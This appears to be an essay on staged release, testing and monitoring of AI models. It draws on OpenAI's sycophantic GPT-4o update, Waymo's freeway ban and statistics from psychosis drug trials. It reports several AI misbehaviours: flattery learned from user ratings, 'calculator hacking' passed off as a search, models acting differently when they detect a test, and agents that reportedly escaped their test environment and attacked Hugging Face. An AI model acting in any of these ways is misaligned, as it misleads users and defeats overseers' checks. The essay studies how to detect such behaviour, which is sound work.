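The trial failed because OpenAI was measuring users' ratings, which rose with the harm. Those ratings depend on both how useful an answer is and how pleasant it is to read. Suppose an update makes answers a little less useful, which lowers approval by 1 point, and much more flattering, which raises it by 3. Approval rises by 2 points and the update passes. A trial with a hundred times as many users would measure that rise more precisely and give the developer more confidence in passing the update.

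OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to help train the update and to help judge it. Since training had pushed the model towards whatever earned a thumbs-up, good ratings in the trial were to be expected and were weak evidence that the model had improved. A clinic that weighs its patients doesn't have this problem, because the reading on the scales doesn't depend on whether the patient likes the drug.

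A rule that any unease among testers stops a launch could block many harmless updates, even if OpenAI's testers look right in hindsight. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, but OpenAI has not published how often that happens. A less disruptive rule would be to look for something to measure whenever testers feel uneasy. If OpenAI had asked its testers what felt off and then written even a rough test for flattery, it would have had a number to compare with the ratings.

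### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, improve its fixed tests and user trials, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. In some cases, it promised to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback.

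OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on a fixed set of messages and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The live measurement is the more important reform, because OpenAI was now measuring the harm itself in a user trial, as well as users' approval.

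The scores, like the thumbs ratings, need some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If similar graders produced both the training scores and the published results, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery those graders detect, and subtler kinds could remain.

OpenAI then added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future releases, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. By March 2026 the company was also simulating long conversations on these subjects, with an artificial user that adapts to what the model writes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), graders check every response in these conversations because some problems may emerge only after many exchanges.

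The alpha phase and the promise to block launches matter most for staged deployment, but are also the hardest to check. A system card describes a model that OpenAI decided to launch, so even a perfect set of cards would not show how often the company held a model back.

### Harms that early users don't show

Flattery is one of several harms that users enjoy. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot for company may rate it highly for that reason. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says emotional dependency is particularly hard to measure, partly because it currently seems rare. Complaints and ratings are of little use for detecting such harms, so a developer has to define them and look for them in the conversations.

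Other harms take time to appear. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations as something the company needs to strengthen. A week-long trial cannot show what happens to a person who talks to a model every evening for six months, just as the short drug trials could not show tardive dyskinesia.

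AI can also harm people who never agreed to use it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the lawsuit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. A court has yet to rule on these allegations.

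The public had no access to these agents, so their exposure, measured by number of users, was as low as possible. But they could act with great freedom, and the state alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed or left out safeguards for the tests. The victim raised the alarm, and it would never have seen a feedback button inside the product.

### Safe first users and misuse

Misuse is the harm that trusted access is worst at revealing, because vetting excludes the people who would attempt it.

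Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguards are weak. If they are weak, an attacker gets past them half the time, and if they are strong, an attacker never does. The developer releases the model to 200 vetted organisations, none of which attempts an attack, and records no incidents. It would have recorded none with weak safeguards too, so the chance that they are weak is still 20%. More organisations or more months would not change that. If three people had made serious attempts and all had failed, the chance would have fallen to about 3%:

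0.2 × 0.5³ ÷ (0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.03

The numbers are invented, but they show that the evidence comes from attempts to misuse the model, so more users add evidence only if they bring more attempts.

The same bias can hide accidents. When Anthropic first tested its Chrome extension, it asked for users whose computers held nothing sensitive. That was a sensible precaution, but a successful attack would do less damage to these users than to ordinary ones, so low losses in such a group are partly a result of who was in it.

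Developers can supply the missing attempts by paying people to attack the model, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable 5. But testers only try the attacks they can think of, and researchers at Amazon still found a gap within three days of the launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) concludes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Without such a list, a developer has no good way to tell which attacks its testers missed.

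### Waymo has something to count

Harm is visible in the release of driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can divide its crashes by the miles it has driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports a more favourable result from Waymo's own analysis, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

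California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. The company had started offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents and a recall of about 4,000 cars. Waymo then brought the rides back gradually, starting with Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

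The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's autonomous cars from state freeways on 11 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the faults. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It kept driving on ordinary streets in California and restricted its freeway service in other states too.

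The DMV based the ban on a handful of events that had not yet hurt anyone but easily could have, since construction crews work in those closures. Waymo's crash rate was excellent, and a regulator who looked only at the average would have left the company alone. OpenAI had trusted the average when it faced a similar conflict between a good average and a few worrying observations.

If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the DMV's ban may have caused some crashes by leading passengers to switch to human drivers. The overall crash figures are not enough to tell whether this happened, because they do not separate freeways from streets or include how often human drivers enter construction closures. But the ban affected only the kind of driving in which the fault had appeared.

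California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out rules from April that require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. For cars, each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles. Companies must report miles travelled, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, so the state sees warning signs as well as crashes. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather, and can adjust each limit almost like a separate dose.

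Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that Waymo expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Neither those phases nor the recall and gradual return prevented the construction-zone fault. The fault still came to light each time because other people can see a car enter a construction site. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, who may be enjoying it.

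### What developers can measure in 2026

The best new instrument gives a developer evidence about ordinary use without exposing anyone to the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method:

1. OpenAI takes a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
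3. The unreleased model writes the next response.
4. Other AI models search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds, which gives a forecast for the release.
5. After the release, OpenAI makes the same counts on real traffic and compares them with the forecast.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether simulated deployment could predict a model's misbehaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. They could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts did so in seven, which is about as many as guessing would get right.

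The exact forecasts were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though they did better where the rate had changed a lot. The worst error was a large underestimate, which is the most serious kind of mistake for a tool meant to warn of trouble. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce.

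Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the simulation should reduce this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It correctly labelled nearly all conventional tests.

The method can also produce a rate similar to Waymo's crashes per mile. The GPT-5.4 card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's responses would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguard is applied, which is about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. Many of these violations may hurt nobody, so the rate does not measure injuries. OpenAI writes that it would investigate if the most important rates got substantially worse, but it gives no threshold for doing so, which leaves the test incomplete as a gate.

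The simulation also has limits. It cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, behaviour that rare could still occur thousands of times daily. The simulation examines one response at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over months. The 2026 study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The people in the sample were talking to the old model, so they could not try whatever the new one makes possible.

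If OpenAI had used this method with a sycophancy grader in April 2025, it would probably have seen the increase before any user did. Without that grader, it would have had to rely on the automated search for new problems to detect the flattery.

Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with the same method, using public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that governments and independent researchers need realistic tests too. OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. Forecasts from public data are therefore accurate enough to catch a large deterioration that a company did not disclose.

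The main public evidence of misuse comes from AI companies' own reports. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Such reports show that a kind of misuse happens, but they cover only what the company caught. If the next report lists twice as many cases, readers cannot tell whether misuse has doubled or detection has improved.

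Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious events. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet judge how much the California requirement reveals. Flattery alone would not have met either law's threshold for reporting.

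The table rates each source of evidence against the four kinds of harm. The ratings are an interpretation.

| Source of evidence | Harms users enjoy | Late harms | Harms to non-users | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from a small user trial | **Misleading** | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Simulation on past conversations | Good, with the right grader | Poor | Poor | Fair for common kinds |
| Simulated long conversations | Good, with the right grader | Fair | Poor | Poor |
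| Paid attackers | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good for attacks they think of |
| Company misuse reports | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair, after the event |
| Legal duty to report incidents | Only if severe | Only if severe | Only if severe | Only if severe |

Early stages of a release are least likely to reveal harm to people who don't use the product, because users' conversations contain little evidence of it and the people affected may not know that an AI system was involved.

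### Can only wide use find the unexpected?

Some developers would reply that a careful first stage cannot replace real use by very large numbers of people. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only once people use a model for the full range of their purposes. OpenAI therefore has reasoning models look for failures after release by studying how users respond, such as when they correct the model or object to what it did.

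The GPT-4o episode supports this argument. OpenAI's tests and trial missed the problem, and wide use exposed it in about three days. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which no fixed test would have revealed.

It is less clear that the number of users made the difference. OpenAI judged trial users' experience mainly through totals and averages. After the launch, users could describe what bothered them, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. A few hundred trial users might have reported the same problem if they had been able to write a sentence about the model, which is presumably the idea behind the alpha phase.

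Calculator hacking also counts against the claim that surprises can only appear after release. It was the one new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, and Williams and colleagues later showed that their automated search would have caught it before launch. However, this is only one case, and they already knew what they were looking for.

Learning from wide use also works best for harms that people notice and dislike. A user who is happy with a flattering answer does not correct it, and the victim of a cyberattack made with the model's help is not in the conversation to report it. Although OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in a day, it could not reverse any impulsive decisions that people had already made on the model's advice.

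## How many users and how much time would a stage need?

A stage needs more users to detect rarer harms and more time to detect harms that appear more slowly. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can find enough people for most tests within a week. Time is scarcer, because the next model often arrives within two or three months. Some harms appear only once nearly everyone has the capability, so no early stage would reveal them, however large or long.

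### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a harm strikes each user independently with probability p. The chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If nothing goes wrong in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

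In the Melbourne risperidone study, none of the 63 patients who completed the first phase had acute dystonia (sudden muscle spasms), but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Dystonia usually appears within days of starting a drug, so all 96 patients who entered the study could arguably be counted, which would lower the limit to about 3%. The table also applies the rule to some AI releases, assuming no recorded harm in any group.

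| Group with no harm | Cases | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing organisations | 50 | 6% |
| Melbourne patients who completed the first phase | 63 | 5% |
| Nolla's first stage | 100 | 3% |
| First testers of Claude for Chrome | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| A very large public trial | 3 million | 1 in a million |

A group of 50 can easily miss a harm that would matter a lot at scale. If 1% of organisations would have a serious accident with a model, there is a 61% chance that a group of 50 would have none. The rule also works only if someone would notice the harm and the first users resemble the later ones, which hand-picked partners often don't.

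A clean record is weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the difference for a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if a model misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts as if it misbehaves on 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is hardly any evidence for the lower rate.

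Improving a test can yield more information than enlarging it. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against weak safeguards and 10% of the time against strong ones, one failed attempt multiplies by nine the odds that the safeguards are strong rather than weak. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in a thousand.

Developers can also get more information out of each prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that a prompt would produce a dangerous answer, even when a single try would almost certainly look safe. The risk from the riskiest prompts in a sample rises fairly predictably as the sample grows, so a small sample can be used to forecast the risk in a large one. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts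 were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, and the method assumes that later users will ask the same kinds of things as the people in the sample.

### Detecting a rise

Many harms already happen without a new model, so the developer needs to know whether the model makes them more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides one of the few published baseline rates. It estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. These are signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of them.

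Suppose a developer gives the new model to a random group of users while a second group of the same size keeps the old one. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two models are equally safe. For a rare harm, each group needs about this many users:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate with the old model, p₂ is the rate with the new one, and 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level.

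| Rise to detect | New rate | Users per group | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 0.14% | 34,000 | 24 and 48 |
| 50% | 0.105% | 112,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 25% | 0.0875% | 400,000 | 280 and 350 |
| 10% | 0.077% | 2.4 million | 1,680 and 1,850 |

Small rises take many users to detect, because halving the difference more than triples the number required, but they can still matter. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the 0.07% alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. Together they imply about 560,000 people a week, so a 10% rise would mean another 56,000.

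OpenAI could run even the largest of these comparisons on 0.6% of ChatGPT's users. A pilot of 1,000 people, like the first one for Claude in Chrome, would be too small for any of them. There would be 0.7 expected cases at the old rate and 1.4 at double that rate, which is too small a difference to detect.

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show the same signs. There are many more messages than users, but treating each message as a separate case would make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because one person in crisis may send dozens of messages with these signs.

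### Large numbers need a reliable count

All of this assumes that the developer can count the harm. OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly. Its system also can't catch enough of the real cases without some false alarms, and the same is true of screening tests for rare diseases.

Extra users can make up for random false alarms. Suppose half of the flagged users are false alarms and the true rate doubles. The flagged rate then rises only from 0.07% to 0.105%, and the developer needs 112,000 users per group instead of the 34,000 it would need without false alarms.

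Adding users to the trial does not help if the new model changes what the detector picks up. For example, if people describe their delusions less openly to the new model, the detector will flag a smaller share of them. Human review helps only partly, because clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were desirable.

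OpenAI also cautions that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. Comparing this year's rate with last year's could therefore show a doubling that never happened. Running the old and new models at the same time, and measuring both with the same detector, avoids that problem.

With many users, a company can quickly detect a problem it already measures. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Monitoring had not caught the flattery in the earlier GPT-4o update because OpenAI was not yet measuring it.

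### Looking every day

The sample sizes above assume that the developer tests only once, at the end. In practice, developers watch their figures constantly. If they apply an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of users, they will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time when nothing has changed. They can also make the opposite mistake, checking until the figures happen to look reassuring and then opening the next stage.

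*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before deployment and using either firm limits or statistical methods designed for repeated looks at the data. It also recommends sorting changes by risk in advance, and using the risk level to decide how large and long the trial is, who must approve the change, and who may roll it back. Clinics settle similar questions when they set a monitoring schedule before the first dose.

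Repeated looks at the data are a particular problem when the developer does not know which failures to look for. In that case, a method called Good–Turing estimation roughly estimates the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 10,000 test sessions contain 20 kinds of failure that appeared only once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 0.2%.

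*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The developer keeps testing until the limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than the standard method's, even when the standard method was not adjusted for repeated checks.

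This is close to a usable gate for unknown failures. It requires test tasks that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a person or system that can recognise a failure when it happens. It also treats all new failures alike, so a 0.2% chance of an unfamiliar formatting error would pass the same threshold as a 0.2% chance of deleting a company's records in an unfamiliar way.

### A budget for harm

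Technology companies have released software in stages for years. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), many took the idea from clinical trials, which move through phases with more and more people. Most companies choose the size of each stage by rough guidelines. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, propose an algorithm that calculates it:

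1. The developer sets a harm budget, the most total damage it will accept during the release, and a small probability of exceeding it, such as 5%.
2. It divides that probability among the stages. With ten equal stages, each gets about 0.5%.
3. In each stage, it gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with users who keep the old version.
4. It uses the results to update its estimate of the average harm per user, how uncertain that estimate is, and how much of the budget remains.
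5. It makes the next group as large as possible while keeping the chance of going over budget within that stage's share. If even a small group would be too risky, it stops adding users.

The target is to give half of the users in a stage the new version, because an even split makes the comparison most precise.

A simplified version shows how much depends on the budget. Suppose that 1,000 people have used a new model without incident, that the harm never happens without the model, and that the developer considered every rate of harm equally likely beforehand. If the budget is k incidents and the developer accepts a 0.5% chance of exceeding it, the largest next group, m, satisfies:

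(m ÷ (1,000 + m))ᵏ⁺¹ = 0.005

| Incidents the developer can accept | Largest next group |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3,480 |
| 5 | 705 |
| 1 | 76 |
| 0 | 5 |

After a stage of 1,000 users with no incidents, a developer that can tolerate 20 minor incidents can more than triple the release, while one that can't tolerate any can add only five users. For catastrophic harms, the method therefore allows almost no release unless the developer starts with strong evidence from elsewhere that the rate is low. The algorithm can use such evidence, but the safety of the release then depends on the quality of the laboratory tests that produced it.

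Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the algorithm mostly in simulations. In four of five scenarios, it exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% limit. They also compared it with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated individual data because the originals were private. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule without a budget in mind, but the schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages. This suggests experienced staff were already doing something similar by judgment.

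In the fifth scenario, the new version became more harmful at every stage, and the algorithm could no longer keep to the budget. The algorithm uses the results of earlier stages to set the size of the next one, so it works only if the harm per user stays about the same or falls. A harm that builds up over months, such as tardive dyskinesia, would make it fail in the same way.

Later work has extended parts of this approach. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) combines several measures into one expected loss and recommends launching a change if that loss is lower for launching than for rolling back. This makes the trade-offs explicit, though someone still has to decide how to weigh a given harm against profit. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on staged releases of AI models when the data they receive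 keeps changing. For example, if a company tests a model during a news crisis, the crisis may affect the results as much as the model does.

### Effects that appear only at full scale

Li, Mao and Bojinov assume that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the new version. This assumption, stated only in a footnote, is reasonable for a redesigned button but often wrong for a powerful AI model.

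The backlog of security flaws in Project Glasswing is a mild example. To use invented numbers, suppose the maintainers of the affected software can fix 1,000 flaws a week. If 200 organisations find 500 a week between them, the maintainers keep up, and the measured harm per organisation is zero. If 2,000 organisations find 5,000 a week, the list of unfixed flaws grows by 4,000 a week. Even a careful analysis of the first 200 organisations would not reveal this problem unless someone also measured how fast the maintainers could work.

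Spillover can hide harm in a smaller trial too. If people with the new model use it to send convincing spam, the spam also reaches people with the old model. Both groups suffer equally, so the comparison shows no difference.

A developer could reduce this problem by releasing to whole companies or towns at once, so that most people who affect each other are in the same group. But each company or town then counts as only one observation, so 50 towns without a disaster leave the same 6% limit as 50 organisations, even if a million people live in them. Some effects, such as those on a national job market or an election, extend beyond any one town.

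Treating an individual patient has no close counterpart to this, because how stiff one person becomes on 2 mg of risperidone does not depend on how many other people are taking it.

### Harms slower than the next model

The rule of three gives the same result for 100 people observed for a year as for 5,200 people observed for a week, because both total 5,200 person-weeks. But a harm that takes six months to develop would not appear during the second group's week of observation.

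Clinics set their waiting times according to the effect they are looking for. In the Melbourne study, McGorry and colleagues began weekly assessments on day 14 but waited until patients had spent four weeks on 2 mg before deciding who had responded. Other effects take much longer to appear, and the intervals between AI model releases are short by comparison.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company may retire each current model. For Claude Fable 5, that date is exactly one year after its release. If the other models' dates also fall one year after release, Anthropic released five Opus models between 5 February and 22 September 2026, six to ten weeks apart, with an average gap of 57 days. The gaps between the three Fable models were 12 weeks and then 10.

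| What the clinic waits for | Time | New Opus models at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a low dose in the Melbourne study | 4 weeks | 0 or 1 |
| First full set of metabolic checks on treatment | 12 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| End of the riskiest period on clozapine | 18 weeks | 2 |
| Yearly physical check | 12 months | 6 |

A developer could therefore finish the equivalent of the four-week check before the next Opus model arrives, but not the 12-week one. Six models would have arrived by the yearly check. In HAMLETT, the Dutch tapering trial, the tapering group's better functioning appeared after three years, enough time for about 19 Opus models.

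OpenAI's intervals are sometimes shorter. Its release notes list GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. OpenAI also makes smaller updates between the main releases. It changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, 13 days after releasing it. Any of these releases or updates could affect a harm that develops slowly, such as emotional reliance.

Other developers' releases make it harder to trace the causes of harms that spread through society. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the main releases of seven developers and found that the average gap between them fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026. The exact figures depend on what counts as a main release. With releases this close together, a researcher who saw a rise in online fraud would have many possible causes to separate.

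Long studies can still be useful when new models are released quickly. If successive models behave alike, evidence about one partly applies to the next. A developer could also keep a small, randomly chosen group of volunteers on an old model for a year or more and compare them with everyone else.

The old model has to stay available for that long. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, according to 9to5Mac, and removed it from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months later. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, roughly 14 months after its release. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model takes it away from researchers in the middle of comparative studies. It keeps the weights, so it could in principle bring a model back for such a study.

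Even then, the comparison group would have used half a dozen models by the end of the year. The study could show that people who always had the newest model were worse off than people who stayed on the old one, but it could not identify which model to withdraw.

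## What does family education do, and who would need it for AI?

Educating families about psychosis probably prevents some relapses, at least while the programme lasts. Relatives see the patient far more often than clinic staff do, so they can notice gradual changes that staff would miss in a short appointment. AI companies now alert some parents when a child may be in danger and publish notes on new models, but there is much less evidence that these measures prevent harm.

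### What families learn

Most families know little about psychosis when it starts. *In this together*, a manual on working with families from the Melbourne service Orygen, tells clinicians to explain the symptoms and diagnosis, the chances of recovery, and the treatment. Clinicians can talk about a "first episode of psychosis" instead of naming a disorder, because the diagnosis may change. They explain that recovery is likely, that relapse can happen, and that nobody can predict the course for a particular person.

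Relatives learn that hallucinations and delusions usually improve sooner than lack of motivation, and that staying on the drug after recovery protects against relapse. They also learn that most patients want to stop taking it at some point, sometimes for good reasons such as side effects. Bhaduri and colleagues want families to know enough about side effects to spot them early.

Clinicians have to repeat all this. One relative recalled leaving meetings with hospital staff as confused as before, until a case manager became the regular person to call. Case managers may contact the family every day or two in the acute phase, and they still get in touch monthly once the patient is well.

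Families also learn the person's own early warning signs, which commonly appear one to four weeks before a relapse. The family and the young person work out what changed first last time, then write a plan. Orygen gives an example from one young woman and her parents, shortened here:

| Stage | Signs | What the family does |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Withdrawal, low energy, loss of interest | Keeps to routines, reduces stress, asks how she has been |
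| Middle | Poor sleep, eating less, vagueness | Encourages her to take her medication and call her case manager |
| Late | Staying indoors, suspicion, fear that someone is monitoring the house | Offers to go with her to an appointment; if that fails, tells her they will call the team, and calls |

In this plan, the family's job is to notice changes, support treatment and help with decisions. Helping with decisions can include speaking up about medication when the patient is too unwell to do so. Orygen warns that relatives who treat every bad mood as a symptom make themselves and the patient anxious.

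### Does it prevent relapse?

Three reviews cover the early years of illness. *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?* (Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo, 2017) covers 14 studies of programmes that ranged from a single three-hour workshop to two years of sessions. *Effectiveness of Family Intervention for Preventing Relapse in First-Episode Psychosis* (Camacho-Gomez and Castellvi, 2020) includes only randomised trials, of which it found 11. Benazzi and colleagues combined 15 studies of family education and examined hospital admissions.

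For longer-standing illness, Cochrane's *Are interventions aimed at people with schizophrenia and their families more effective* (2024) covers 26 randomised trials, mostly of people who had been ill for 2.5 to 13 years. The table gives risk ratios, where 0.58 means a 42% lower risk than in the comparison group.

| Review | Patients | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
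| Claxton and colleagues | Early psychosis | Relapse: 0.58 (0.34 to 1.00) at the end of the programme, 0.98 (0.32 to 2.99) later | Some studies not randomised |
| Camacho-Gomez and Castellvi | First episode | Relapse: 0.42 (0.29 to 0.61) up to 24 months | Published trials only; definitions of relapse varied |
| Benazzi and colleagues | First episode | Hospital admission: 0.64 (0.45 to 0.90) | Some studies not randomised |
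| Cochrane | Long-standing illness | Relapse: 0.66 (0.49 to 0.89) up to a month after the programme | Four small trials, 229 people; low certainty |

All four suggest a benefit during or soon after the programme, but whether it lasts is much less clear. Claxton and colleagues had only three studies with later results, and without the one from Hong Kong the risk ratio rises to 1.50 (1.02 to 2.22). A ratio above 1 means more relapses with the family programmes, so the paper's description of this result as favouring them appears to be a mistake. The result doesn't show that the programmes cause relapse, because one of the two remaining studies compared families who took part with families who had refused or had never received an offer, and those families may have differed in other ways.

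The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Psychosocial and psychological interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia* (Bighelli, Rodolico and colleagues, 2021) estimated an odds ratio of 0.56 for family education compared with usual care. A few months later, *Family interventions for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, by largely the same team (Rodolico, Bighelli and colleagues), put it at 0.18. If 40 of every 100 patients would relapse within a year under usual care, about 27 would relapse on the first estimate and 11 on the second. The two analyses sorted the programmes differently and included different trials. The researchers rated the certainty of both estimates as moderate at best. The analyses also differ on whether education alone works better or worse than more elaborate family therapy.

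The evidence that family programmes reduce the burden on carers is stronger for long-standing illness than for early psychosis. In long-standing illness, Cochrane found with moderate certainty that they do, based on eight trials with 563 people. In early psychosis, Claxton and colleagues found a fairly large reduction by the end of the programme (0.72 standard deviations), but it had faded by follow-up. Benazzi and colleagues found no significant effect.

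Nobody knows which of the family's jobs accounts for the benefit. Bhaduri and colleagues write that young people with involved families are more likely to take their medication, but Cochrane is very uncertain whether the programmes improve this. Claxton and colleagues found that relatives became less critical of the patient, and harsh criticism at home is associated with more relapses. The programmes may therefore work partly by making the home calmer, and a company that copied only the warnings would miss that effect. Very short programmes also look weak, since one or two sessions of family education did not significantly reduce relapse in Rodolico and colleagues' analysis.

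Even in psychiatry, education for relatives remains underused and often depends on the initiative of individual clinicians, according to *Psychoeducation for Relatives of Young Adults with First-Episode Psychosis* (2025).

### Noticing change: alerts to parents

The closest AI counterpart to a relative who notices change is a parent who gets an alert. OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, after promising that expert advice would guide the alerts so that they supported trust between parents and teenagers. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and both must agree. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes what happens next:

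1. Software flags messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm.
2. A small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress.
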